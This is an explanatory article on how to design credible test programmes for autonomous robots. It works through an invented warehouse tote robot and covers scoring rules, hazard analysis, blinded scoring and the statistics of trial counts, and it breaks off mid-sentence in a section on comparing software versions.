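# Testing autonomous robots: what a credible test programme requires

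## What a robot test programme is for

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out without a person steering each movement. The large majority of robots now at work in industry instead follow a script or an operator's remote commands, according to a March 2026 survey of robot capabilities by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. An engineer can test a scripted welding arm by checking that it repeats one motion within tolerance. But a robot that chooses its own motions will eventually meet a situation that nobody listed in advance, and the engineer cannot look up what it will do there.

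A test programme is a planned series of trials that provides evidence for a stated claim about an autonomous robot, for example that it completes a job at a given rate, or that it injures people no more often than a given limit. A trial is one attempt at a task from a defined starting state, which the testers score by a fixed rule. The maker needs the results before shipping the robot, and the buyer needs them before using it around staff.

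The example here is an invented warehouse robot with wheels and one arm. In each eight-hour shift, it moves 300 totes (plastic storage boxes) from shelves to a conveyor, along aisles where people also walk. Its maker claims that it succeeds with 99% of totes and needs at most one intervention (help from outside) per shift on average. At 99%, the robot fails with about three totes per shift, so both claims can hold only if it can carry on by itself after most failures, for instance by leaving a jammed tote on its shelf and going on to the next. Neither figure measures the safety of people in the aisles.

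### From sensors to motors

The tote robot works in a loop. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey of the field around the same loop. Cameras and a laser scanner measure the shelf, the tote and the aisle, while sensors in the joints measure the position of the arm. The policy, a program that is usually a trained neural network, turns these measurements into the next movement, such as a target position for the gripper. A controller converts the target into motor commands, pushing each joint harder the further it is from where it should be. The motors move the arm, the cameras record the changed scene, and the loop starts again.

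The parts of a robot's control system run at different speeds. Gao and colleagues describe a robot hand that rotates two balls, in which the upper layer picks actions 10 times a second and the controller beneath it runs 1,000 times a second. The slower layer always acts on slightly old information. If 0.3 seconds pass between the camera image and the movement, a person walking at 1.4 metres a second will be about 40 centimetres from where the image shows them.

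The controller can correct only errors in carrying out a movement. It can keep the arm on course under a heavy load, but if the policy has chosen the wrong tote, the controller will move the arm accurately to the wrong tote. Observers also cannot tell the cause of a failure from the symptom alone. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. An observer sees the same empty gripper whether the estimate of the cup's position was out of date, the grip did not suit the cup, or the movement started late.

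### Why a small change can defeat a learned policy

The most capable policies for handling objects learn largely by imitation. People guide the robot through a task many times, and training adjusts a neural network until it produces similar movements from similar sensor readings. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford doctoral thesis (Agia, 2026), reports that such models remain sensitive to the shape and position of objects, lighting, the wording of the instruction and irrelevant features of the scene. Because the robot's responses to these factors are learned rather than programmed, nobody can tell from the code which factors will matter.

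Part of the trouble is that small errors compound. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains that training covers the states a competent demonstrator visited. A slight error by the policy puts the robot in a state the demonstrator was unlikely to enter, where its next movement is likely to be worse. *RobustVLA* (2025) reports from experiments that a policy trained by imitation cannot return to the intended path once a single action strays from it, because its training data seldom contain recoveries. The people who recorded demonstrations for the tote robot presumably took care not to drop totes, so the robot would have hardly any example of what to do after dropping one.

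A robot can also fail because its policy has learned a shortcut, even if it has made no earlier error. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) defines shortcut learning as using a correlation that is easier to learn than the intended rule, so that the policy fails when the correlation no longer holds. Agia tested this with a robot arm that had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each motion appeared more often with a particular background colour. Agia then tested the policy only against white, the colour associated with the horizontal pull. The policy often pulled horizontally whether or not there was a book on top, which made the stacked book fall. It succeeded in 44% of 25 trials. When Agia rebalanced the demonstrations and retrained the policy, success rose to 84%.

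In another of Agia's tasks, the arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations showed it sliding the bin and one third showed it lifting the bin first, and the trained policy always slid it. Agia then shifted the weight inside the bin, which no camera could detect, and the policy failed every time. Both tasks show that a change too slight for a bystander to notice can make a policy fail. They were designed to cause such failures, so the percentages don't measure how often they happen in a warehouse.

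Simulated tests suggest that the problem is widespread. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLAs that do well on LIBERO, a common set of simulated handling tasks, changing one thing at a time. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, one of the better models, fell from 97.1% to 59.7% when the camera moved and to 37.2% when the arm started from a different pose. New background textures lowered it by less than five points, although the background had decided the outcome at Agia's bookshelf. Which changes do harm depends on which features happened to occur together in the training data, and testers have to find those changes by trial. Fei and colleagues also changed the instruction to request the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, but the models tended to carry on with the original task.

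A model can score high on a familiar benchmark and still have this weakness. SimpleVLA-RL has a reported score of 99.1% on LIBERO, but it scored 8.0% when Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-GAUGE*, ran it on new simulated tasks without further training. New tasks are a harsher test than a moved camera. Extra training aimed at the gaps that the tests exposed can partly correct the weakness. Such training raised another model's score by 72.4 points on scenarios held back from that training.

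### One dropped tote

Suppose the tote robot is reaching for a tote when its camera image freezes for a second. The frozen image is a *fault*, a defect or disturbance in a part of the system. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing, gives wrong or missing code as examples of faults. For a whole robot, the term must also cover problems in sensors, joints and network links.

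The gripper, guided by the old image, closes off-centre, and the tote slips to the floor, upright and undamaged. The robot is now in a *deviation*, a state outside the normal course of the task from which it can still finish. If it picks up the tote and delivers it to the conveyor without outside help, it has made a *recovery*. The scoring rule determines whether that tote counts as a success, which is one reason to write the rule before the trials begin.

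Suppose instead that the tote lands on its side and spills its contents. The spill breaks the success rule, so the outcome is a *failure*. A failure like this can be harmless or dangerous, depending on whether somebody's foot was underneath. The robot then lowers its arm, halts clear of the walkway and signals for attention. This is a *safe stop*, which ends the task in a state that endangers nobody. A safe stop is useful, but it is neither a success nor a recovery, and recording it as either overstates the robot's performance.

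A worker then clears the spill and restarts the machine. This is an *intervention*, meaning any help from outside the robot that it needs to continue. An operator who takes over by video link from another building is also intervening, even though a visitor to the warehouse wouldn't see it. One business that uses policies from the robotics company Physical Intelligence has a team of such operators. On a page Physical Intelligence published in February 2026, the business credited the newest policy with higher success rates and "less fatigue for our remote intervention team". The mean time between interventions (MTBI) is the running time divided by the number of interventions, so the maker of the tote robot is in effect claiming an MTBI of at least eight hours.

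A robot can fail even when none of its components is broken, as it did when the book fell at Agia's bookshelf. Testers have to rearrange the robot's surroundings to find failures of that kind, as well as break components to find failures like the frozen camera.

### Capability, reliability and safety

A robot's *capability* is whether it can do a task at all. Its *reliability* is how often it does the task under stated operating conditions, which are the written range of places, lighting, objects, people and robot states that the claim covers. Its *safety* is how rarely it harms anyone, whether or not it completes the task. People confuse the three in conversation, and sellers benefit from the confusion in their sales material.

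A robot may be able to do a task without doing it reliably. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence published results on a "Robot Olympics", a set of hard manual tasks that Benjie Holson had proposed, such as turning a key in a lock. Its videos showed robots doing things that few robots had done. The company also reported that the policies were often inconsistent and that the average success rate was 52%, though it had not tried to maximise that rate. At that rate, a tote robot would fail on 144 of its 300 totes.

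High reliability may not be evidence of safety around people. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stows many kinds of goods, works in real warehouses, and roboticists interviewed by Epoch AI put reliability in such deployments above 99%, possibly at 99.9%. Nothing suggests that Vulcan is dangerous, but it works in a zone without people, so its picking record is no evidence of what it would do with a person in reach. The empty zone protects people, and a tote robot in a shared aisle has no such zone. Capability is no better a guide to safety. Humanoid robots can walk, but in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks discusses problems that engineers still have to solve before people can safely be near a walking humanoid.

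A robot can also be safe and nearly useless. If the tote robot stopped whenever its scanner detected a person anywhere in the aisle, it would probably hurt nobody, but in a busy warehouse it might move only forty totes a shift. Gao and colleagues describe a related tension in which fewer human interventions may cut costs, but withholding help that the robot needs can undermine both safety and the task.

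The amount of evidence needed also differs. One unaided success establishes capability. Measuring reliability requires counting successes and failures and calculating a confidence bound, which is the lowest reliability still compatible with that count. Serious harm should be so rare that no practical number of trials could demonstrate safety on its own, so safety standards also cover how engineers design the machine.

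### Why a successful demonstration is weak evidence

Most buyers first see a robot in a video or on a stage. Sergey Levine, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Ars Technica (*The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet*, 2026) that there is always a gap between what somebody can show in a demonstration and what the robot can do. A robot may pour a glass of wine, but Levine says pouring from any bottle into any glass in any room is a lot harder than one backflip on stage. His warning carries some weight because his own company publishes robot videos.

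The people who stage a demonstration choose its conditions. Dipam Patel, a robotics researcher at Purdue University, advised readers of the same article to check whether the robot is in a new place or repeating a task where it trained, whether the footage runs at two or four times normal speed, and whether an operator is controlling the robot remotely. Even a robot that performs without trickery or remote control may interact little with its surroundings. Fortune (2025) reported that Deepak Pathak, head of the robotics company Skild AI, showed an audience one of its robots skipping down a sidewalk, then pointed out that it was interacting with nothing except the ground.

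The makers of a demonstration video also choose which attempt to show. A robot that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten tries (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and one success is enough for a video. With editing, even one complete success may be unnecessary. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist quoted in NYU's *Elon Musk's humanoid robot*, noted that nearly every shot in a Tesla video lasted two or three seconds. He said that the lack of a single shot covering a whole task usually suggests that the robot does not perform it well.

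The choice that viewers notice least is when to stop the demonstration. Suppose the maker of the tote robot invites a buyer to watch and stops after the robot has moved twenty totes without a failure. A robot with a true success rate of 97% would manage such a run more often than not (0.97²⁰ is about 0.54). Over a full shift it would fail with nine totes, three times as many as the maker's claim allows. An hour of uncut video is better evidence than a highlights reel, but someone still chose which hour to show.

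## Stating the claim and scoring the trials

A maker who can choose which hour to show can also decide afterwards what the robot was supposed to do in it. Writing the claim down before the first trial removes that freedom. "It works reliably" can never fail a test, because the speaker can put any bad result down to conditions that the claim did not cover. A testable version for the tote robot might read:

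> Hardware revision C, running software release 4.2, carries closed totes of 2 to 15 kg from shelves 0.3 to 1.8 metres high to the conveyor. The aisles are lit, dry and at least 1.8 metres wide, with up to four people walking in them. The warehouse system requests totes, and the robot places at least 99% of them upright on the belt, undamaged and with their contents inside, within three minutes and without outside help. It needs at most one intervention per eight hours of running. The test must support both figures with 95% confidence.

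The claim names a version because a software change can greatly alter how well a robot performs. Retraining alone nearly doubled the success rate of Agia's bookshelf robot. If the maker of the tote robot updates the policy after 500 trials, those trials don't measure the robot it now sells. The maker also has to pick the version before seeing its scores, because training produces many snapshots of a policy and the best score among them is probably partly due to luck. *Mulligan* (2026), a paper on collecting robot training data, fixed in advance which snapshot would count in its simulated tests.

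The *unit of exposure* is whatever the rate is counted against, such as a tote, an hour or a shift. A robot that succeeds with 99% of totes will complete a 300-tote shift without a failure only about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, if failures are independent), so a seller will prefer to quote the rate per tote. For harm to people, an hour is a better unit than a tote, since the robot can run into somebody between totes. The claim also counts totes *requested*, so the robot cannot raise its score by skipping the awkward ones.

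The lower 95% confidence bound on the robot's success rate must reach 99%. The robot must therefore succeed in more than 99% of the trials, by a margin that depends on the number of trials.

### From hazards to test conditions

The operating conditions in the claim describe where the robot must work, but not when it could hurt somebody. Engineers look for those moments with a hazard analysis. One widely used method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the losses to prevent, such as an injured worker, and works back to the hazards that could cause them. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to learned policies, gives the usual definition of a hazard as a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss in some worst-case surroundings. For example, "moving too fast to stop before reaching the nearest person" is a hazard whatever the cause, but a wet floor or a broken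 scanner is not a hazard in itself.

STPA suits robots with learned policies because it can identify hazards even when nothing has broken. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that many accidents now come from unsafe interactions between parts that each work correctly. The analysts take each command and ask whether it could be unsafe if it is missing, given when it shouldn't be, given too early or too late, or applied for too long or too short a time. Asking these questions about the tote robot's braking command produces a list of trials.

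| How braking can be unsafe | Example in the aisle | Condition to test |
|---|---|---|
| The robot does not brake | It fails to detect a worker crouching at a low shelf | Mannequins crouching, kneeling and standing |
| It brakes when braking does harm | A hard stop throws a tote off the raised gripper | Hard stops with the heaviest tote at the greatest height |
| It brakes too late | Somebody steps out from behind a full shelf | A moving mannequin that emerges at walking speed |
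| It releases the brake too soon | It drives on while the tote hides a person from the scanner | A mannequin standing in the tote's shadow |

Analysts cannot identify the causes of an unsafe command by inspecting a learned policy, so *RL-STPA* searches for them by experiment. No analysis lists every danger, so the tote robot also needs long periods of ordinary operation in which nobody has staged one.

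The team should grade failures by severity before testing begins. A tote left on its shelf wastes a minute of someone's time, spilled goods are more serious, and a blow to a person may be enough to end the programme. If the team waits until the first collision to decide how severe a collision is, everyone involved will have a reason to understate it.

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, show how to grade severity with a number. Their limits come from safety standards, hardware ratings and similar references, never from the behaviour of the policies under test. For contact force in simulation, they set a limit of 200 newtons and call 400 newtons severe. The severity of a contact with force *F* above the limit is then

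severity = min(1, (*F* − 200) / (400 − 200)).

A contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and one of 500 newtons scores 1, although a yes-or-no rule would treat them alike. The simulated scenes contained no people, so the tote robot's limits for human contact have to come from the safety standards rather than from these figures.

### What counts as success

In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate above the table, put the cup down and tip it over. Two of them thought the robot had failed and the third thought it had succeeded. They advise writing a scoring rule before the first trial, which in this case would cover the ice, the cup and the table. Later work on robot testing often follows this advice. The person who designed the behaviour should write the rule and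 somebody else should score with it, because a second reader will notice what the designer left out.

A good rule also specifies when to judge a trial. *Rho* (2026), a report on a VLA for two-armed robots, judges every trial at the end of the time limit. A plug must still be in its socket then, and a stacked object must still be standing. A safety stop counts as a failure. For the tote robot, a sensible time might be five seconds after the gripper lets go, so that a badly placed tote has time to topple. The robot's own report that it has finished also matters, because the warehouse system will act on it. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) fails a trial if the robot reports completion too early or never reports it.

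Engineers want to know how far a failed trial got. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), where a robot arm moves a chess king, the scorer records the highest of six milestones the robot reached, from touching the piece to standing it entirely inside the target square. Such a scale can show which step fails. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a policy that flipped a pancake in all 23 trials but served it in only 4, so the problem was lifting the pancake after the flip.

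Buyers have less use for partial progress, because a tote that gets four fifths of the way to the conveyor has not been delivered. On one stacking task, *Rho* reports 85.8% average progress and 70.0% success, and uses progress only for diagnosis. A maker that advertised the progress figure instead of the success rate would gain nearly 16 percentage points without improving the robot. A coarse progress scale can also hide what went wrong. *SPECOLA* (2026) examined a bowl-stacking benchmark on which one policy's six failures had all scored 15 out of 100. Measuring each requirement separately, such as the tilt and spacing of the bowls, showed that two of the six trials had failed in opposite ways.

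The time limit on a trial can affect the success rate as much as the choice of policy does. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, a Toyota Research Institute study, Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) let operators decide when a physical trial had stopped making progress, but used a fixed limit in simulation. When they applied the simulation's shorter limit to recordings of the physical trials, success at turning a mug upright fell from 84% to 46% for a policy trained only on that task. On a second task, placing a kiwi fruit in the middle of a table, success fell from 44% to 20% for a policy trained only on that task and from 82% to 70% for one with broader training. The shorter limit therefore widened the gap between those two policies from 38 to 50 percentage points.

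A trial's time limit should come from the job. At 300 totes in eight hours, the tote robot has an average of 96 seconds per tote. A limit of three minutes for a single tote leaves time for a recovery, and a robot that took three minutes every time would miss the shift total. *GenPA* (2026) set a 50-second limit for moving a connector between ports, then usefully confirmed that the limit had not cut off any trial that was still making progress.

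### Damage and near misses

A trial can count as a success even if the robot did something unsafe on the way, because success rules tend to describe only the goal. Fan and colleagues added safety checks to two simulated benchmarks without changing the tasks or success rules. In the tabletop trials, fifteen policies each succeeded more than 90% of the time but broke a safety rule in 18% to 28% of trials. In simulated kitchens, each policy broke one in 38% to 56% of its *successful* trials. Some of these violations are small, since pushing a neighbouring object more than 5 millimetres counts. The share of unsafe trials also depends on how many hazards the scenes contain. In *SafeStage* (2026), which builds its scenes around hazards, 70.84% of successful trials were unsafe.

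Testers should record success and safety separately. *MANIGUARD* (2026) classifies every trial as a safe success, unsafe success, safe failure or unsafe failure. A robot that never moves will have only safe failures, so the benchmark also measures whether the robot engaged with the task. Safety checks are most important in failed trials, because *SafeManip* (2026) found that policies handled a risky situation badly about 1.7 to 7 times as often in failed trials as in successful ones.

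A scorer who looks only at outcomes will not record a near miss, because nobody is harmed. Suppose the tote robot must stay at least half a metre from anyone while it is moving. The testers can score each encounter by its margin, the closest distance minus 0.5 metres, so passing at 0.6 metres scores +0.1 and passing at 0.3 metres scores −0.2. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend such signed margins, which software can compute from recorded sensor data. If the margins shrink after a software update, the team gets a warning before anybody is hurt.

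### What published results leave out

Published research often omits basic details of its trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on learned control of robot hands. Of these, 98 gave a success criterion, and no two criteria were the same. One paper counted a grasp as successful if the hand held the object 10 centimetres above the table for 20 seconds, while another accepted half a second in simulation. Only 70 of the 113 papers stated the number of trials behind their results. Of the 89 that used a real robot, 19 did not report how many times they ran it. Abuelsamen warns that he may have overlooked some values, so the true number of papers reporting them could be somewhat higher. Without a trial count, a buyer cannot calculate a confidence bound for a success rate, which makes the rate of little use.

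Kress-Gazit and colleagues ask testers to report raw counts, the dates of the trials, the starting conditions and how those conditions relate to the training data. They also ask for a description of the failures, which matters because a warehouse might tolerate one kind of fault and not another. In one of their comparisons, two policies for placing an energy bar on a tray succeeded 13 and 14 times out of 20. The first usually failed because it fumbled the grasp, while the second grasped the bar every time but sometimes put it in the wrong place.

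### Why the order of trials matters

A robot's surroundings change even when nobody means to change them. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After somebody reorganised the laboratory, they ran the same policy from the same starting conditions and it failed in all eight trials.

Google measured this drift on a much larger scale. *The Importance of A/B Testing in Robotics* (Bose and Kuang, 2021) describes two robots that moved identical foam dice from one bin to another about 33,000 times over more than five months. The software and the model stayed the same throughout. Bose and Kuang compared the earlier periods with the last two weeks. If nothing had changed, nearly all the differences should have been compatible with zero, but only one was. A reader who didn't know the set-up would have concluded that the robot performed best in weeks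 13 and 14 and worst in weeks 9 and 10. When Bose and Kuang shuffled the same trials into random groups, the differences disappeared.

Possible influences on the drift include worn parts, changing light and battery charge. Alternating the versions under comparison in random order helps because it tends to expose each to a similar mix of good and bad conditions. More trials in each period would only have measured the drift more precisely.

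Barreiros and colleagues applied that principle to test whether large behaviour models, which are policies trained on many tasks, outperform policies trained on a single task. They ran 1,800 physical trials, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. For every starting arrangement, the operator ran each policy once, in random order, without knowing which one was running. Between runs, the operator put the objects back by matching the live camera view to a stored image. Across tasks, the large models did better than the single-task policies after some extra training on the task. In laying a breakfast tray, a large model needed only 15% of the demonstrations to outperform a single-task policy trained on all of them.

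The study is strong evidence about which kind of training works better, but much weaker evidence of how reliable a product would be, because the team deliberately made the tasks hard. They aimed for success rates near 50%, where differences are easiest to detect. The maker of the tote robot, by contrast, claims an absolute success rate, and running the trials in random order does not stop a bad week from skewing that rate. The maker therefore has to spread the trials over many days, several robots and different operators, and report the results day by day so that a buyer can see how much performance drifts.

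### Scorers who do not know which policy is running

A scorer who hopes that the new version is better will tend to score unclear trials in its favour. Hiding the version from the scorer is mostly a software task. In *Being-H0.7* (2026), all the policies run behind one server, which shuffles their order and hides from the operator which one is active. Kress-Gazit and colleagues would also exclude the people who recorded the demonstrations from scoring, since they know how to arrange a scene so that the robot succeeds.

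The tote team can blind its scorers even when there is only one version to test. It can mix in trials of the previous release and not tell the scorers which release each video shows. The trials of the old release also serve as a check on drift.

Even careful scorers disagree. Barreiros and colleagues had a second group rescore about 27% of their trials, and the two groups differed on success in 2.31% of those trials. That hardly matters when policies succeed half the time, but the tote robot is supposed to fail with only 1% of totes. The same level of disagreement would be more than twice the failure rate the team is trying to measure. The team needs a simpler rule, or several scorers for each doubtful trial. *RoboDojo* (2026), a public benchmark, uses three independent scorers, publishes the videos and lets entrants appeal.

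### Letting a model do the scoring

Watching thousands of trials takes a lot of labour, so many researchers now score them with a vision-language model, which takes a video and the instruction and outputs a judgement of whether the robot succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such scorers on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. Three quarters of the failures occurred naturally, and the rest were staged or edited.

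The study reports *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a scorer recognises. Guessing gives 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. Models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than all but the smallest general-purpose model. A majority vote of the three strongest models reached 0.78, at about three times the cost.

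Accuracy depended on what the scorer had to see. The models did well when they could clearly see whether an object had moved to the right place. On assembly work, where success may depend on whether a peg is fully seated, none exceeded 0.60. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to report success, although Navasardyan and colleagues studied the reasoning behind this bias in only one model. Cropping the video to the part of the scene that decides the outcome raised the best model's score by 2.3 points.

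An accuracy of 0.77 is too low to check a claim of 99%. Suppose the tote robot moves 297 totes correctly and fails with three. A scorer that is right 77% of the time about both successes and failures would report about 229 successes, or 76%. It would mark about 68 successes as failures, and probably one of the three failures as a success. Newer models may do better than Gemini 3 Flash, which dates from 2025. But FailBench contains only arms at tables, so even an excellent score on it would not show how well a model judges a moving robot in an aisle. The maker has to check any automatic scorer against human scorers on recordings of its own robot.

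Simpler instruments will often be enough for totes. A barcode reader on the conveyor can confirm that the right tote arrived, and a weighing belt can detect missing contents. People still need to score damage, near misses, contact with a person and any trial on which the instruments disagree. They should also review a random sample of the trials that the automatic scorer passed, because reviewing only the reported failures would miss any failure it wrongly scored as a success.

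### Discarded trials, help and stopping

A team can ruin an honest scoring rule by choosing which trials to score. The chess study never discards a failed trial, and it repeats a trial only for a mistake in the set-up, such as a king on the wrong square. *Rho* also repeats a trial if an unrelated camera, communication or hardware fault spoils it before the policy has done anything meaningful. That is fair in a comparison of policies. But the tote robot's claim covers the whole machine, so its camera faults have to count, because they can leave the buyer with an idle robot however good the policy is.

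Some exclusions are legitimate if the team makes them without knowing the result. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) dropped five sets of trials before scoring because the operator could not reproduce their layouts reliably, and reports the number and the reason. Barreiros and colleagues lost 104 simulated trials, mostly single ones, to problems such as failed uploads, and list them by task. If a recording of the tote robot goes missing, the cautious course is to count that tote as a failure.

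The programme needs an equally firm rule for human help, because warehouse staff help without thinking about it. If a worker straightens a crooked tote in passing, the team logs an intervention, counts the tote as a failure and keeps the clock running. If an operator presses the emergency stop to prevent a collision, the team also counts the trial as a failure and grades it by what the robot was about to do.

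The team also has to decide in advance when the whole test ends, either after a set number of totes and hours or by a statistical rule for stopping early. Otherwise the team can keep testing until a lucky streak raises the average and then stop. A severe failure should halt the trials at once, and everything up to that point stays in the results. The maker may then repair the fault, but the repaired robot is a new version and its count starts from zero.

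## How many trials and hours are enough

Restarting the count after a repair is expensive, because a claim of 99% takes hundreds of trials to support. If a robot's true success rate is *p* and its trials are independent, the chance that it succeeds *n* times in a row is *pⁿ*. A robot that falls just short of 99% can still manage a long unbroken run by luck, so the run has to be long enough to make such luck rare. At 95% confidence, that means no more than one time in twenty:

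0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives the zero-failure rule:

*n* = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(target success rate) = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The tote robot therefore needs 299 straight successes. Because ln 0.05 is close to −3, dividing 3 by the tolerable failure rate gives nearly the same answer. Claiming a 90% success rate requires 29 straight successes, and claiming 99.9% requires 2,995.

The 95% means that a robot less than 99% reliable would pass the test at most one time in twenty, not that a robot that passed has a 95% chance of being good enough.

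One failure doesn't prove that the robot is below 99%, but a test that tolerates a failure has to be longer. The chance of no failure or one failure must now stay within 5%:

0.99ⁿ + *n* × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest *n* that works is 473. The table repeats the calculation for higher numbers of failures. It also gives the equivalent hours for the claim about interventions, calculated with the formulas that follow.

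| Failures or interventions allowed | Trials to show 99% | Hours to show an MTBI of 8 hours | Chance that a 99.5% robot passes the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 24 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 38 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 50 | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 62 | 46% |

The last column matters to the maker because a robot that succeeds 99.5% of the time, which comfortably satisfies the claim, would still fail the shortest test nearly four times in five. To give such a robot about an 80% chance of passing, the maker would have to plan roughly 1,940 trials and allow up to 12 failures. The shortest test suits a maker who has good reason to think the robot is far better than claimed.

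### A bound for any result

Often a buyer has only a published count of successes and wants to know what it supports. The exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper-Pearson bound, answers that for *k* successes in *n* trials. It is the success rate *L* at which a robot would do that well or better only 5% of the time:

Σ (from *i* = *k* to *n*) C(*n*, *i*) *Lⁱ* (1 − *L*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* trials out of *n*. If every trial succeeded, the formula simplifies to *L* = 0.05^(1/*n*). Many papers report a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% chance of error into 2.5% at each end. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the lower end of that interval is about 83% (0.025^(1/20) ≈ 0.83), so the robot might still drop one tote in six. The one-sided bound is 86%.

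A shift with three failures in 300 totes has an observed success rate of 99%, but its one-sided lower confidence bound is 97.4%, so the maker cannot claim 99% from that shift.

*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) uses a tighter bound. It adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes before solving a similar equation. For 20 successes out of 20, a draw of 0.5 raises the one-sided bound from 86% to 89%. The method keeps its stated confidence over many uses, but two teams with identical results will report different bounds. That makes it awkward for a contract, because a seller might be tempted to draw again to get a higher bound.

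### From trials to hours

The team counts interventions against running time. If they arrive at a constant average rate of one every *M* hours, the number in *T* hours follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of none is e^(−*T*/*M*). Setting this to 0.05 gives *T* ≈ 3*M*, so the tote robot must run for 24 hours without an intervention to show an MTBI of eight hours. If *k* interventions occur, the required time solves

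Σ (from *i* = 0 to *k*) e^(−*T*/*M*) (*T*/*M*)ⁱ / *i*! = 0.05

For one intervention, *T*/*M* is 4.74 and the test takes about 38 hours.

A constant failure rate means that hour 500 is no riskier than hour 5, so three robots running for one shift each provide the same evidence as one robot running for three shifts. Real robots wear, so this assumption fails. Butler and Finelli of NASA pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that a changing rate makes testing harder, because the team has to estimate the rate at each stage of use. Running a new robot for 24 hours without a failure is weak evidence of how reliable it will be in its sixth month, and long continuous runs need their own protocols.

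### When 300 trials are worth 77

Every formula so far treats trials as independent. Vincent and colleagues explain that the outcome of one trial must not influence another, and that conditions must not shift between trials, as they do when the sun sets during a test. Trials in one session are rarely independent, because they share the same light, floor, battery and camera calibration, and often the same operator. If a smear on the lens spoils one grasp, it will probably spoil the next.

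Statisticians measure this resemblance with the *intra-cluster correlation*, which is 0 for independent trials and 1 if every trial in a session has the same outcome. For a robot that fails with 1% of totes, a correlation of 0.1 means that once one tote in a session has failed, any other tote in that session has about an 11% chance of failing. The *design effect* turns the correlation into a discount on the number of trials:

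design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × correlation

where *m* is the number of trials per session. For 300 trials in ten sessions of 30, with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. The 300 trials are worth about 300 / 3.9 ≈ 77 independent ones. If all of them succeeded, they would support a success rate of 96% instead of 99%.

Many short, varied sessions are equivalent to far more independent trials than a few long ones. At this correlation, ten sessions can never be equivalent to more than 100 independent trials, however many totes the robot moves in each. Three full shifts would supply the 24 hours for the MTBI claim and 900 totes, but those totes would be equivalent to only about 29 independent trials. Sixty sessions of five totes would be equivalent to 214.

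The 0.1 is only an illustration, and real values can be much higher. Arkhangelskiy (2026) measured correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 between the times of different placements in the same run of *PhAIL*, a public benchmark in which a robot arm moves objects between bins. With about 4.4 placements per run, these correlations implied a design effect of roughly 3. The estimated design effect was 2.25 for the statistic that the benchmark uses to compare policies, so each run provides about as much information as two independent placements.

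The tote team cannot estimate the correlation from a test without failures, since every outcome is the same. It has to use results from an earlier release, or a measurement that varies even among successes, such as the time per tote. The design effect is also only approximate when there are few failures, so the team should plan with a pessimistic value.

Trials under one arrangement can even rank policies in an order that reverses under another. Arkhangelskiy varied which side the camera and the destination bin were on. With both on the same side, the policy GR00T completed 57.8% of its work and the policy OpenPI 51.1%. With them on opposite sides, GR00T fell to 35.6% and OpenPI only to 45.0%.

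### Stopping early

A team that planned 299 trials and sees a failure at tote 180 will be tempted to switch to the 473-trial plan. Allowing that switch gives a robot with a true success rate of exactly 99% a second way to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Extending the test again after another failure raises the chance further.

A *sequential test* lets the team check the results repeatedly. One version tests whether the robot's success rate is above 99%. The team starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, after each success and by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1, after each failure. If the true success rate is 99% or lower, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most one in twenty. The team can therefore check the score after every tote and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

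A run with no failures passes after 332 totes, 33 more than the fixed test requires. Each failure adds about 254 to the number of successes needed, so a run with one failure takes 587 trials, compared with 473 in the fixed test. The extra trials let the tester avoid guessing the number of failures in advance. The 0.999 is the maker's estimate of the robot's success rate, chosen before the test. A bad estimate wastes trials, but the 5% limit still holds. The multipliers come from the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

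### Comparing two versions

When the maker wants to know whether release 4.3 is better than release 4.2, both success rates are uncertain. The team can run each release from the same starting arrangement and compare the outcomes in pairs. Pairs in which both succeed or both fail do not show which is better. If *d* is the share of pairs in which exactly one succeeds, and Δ is the difference in success rate that the team wants to detect, the number of pairs needed is about

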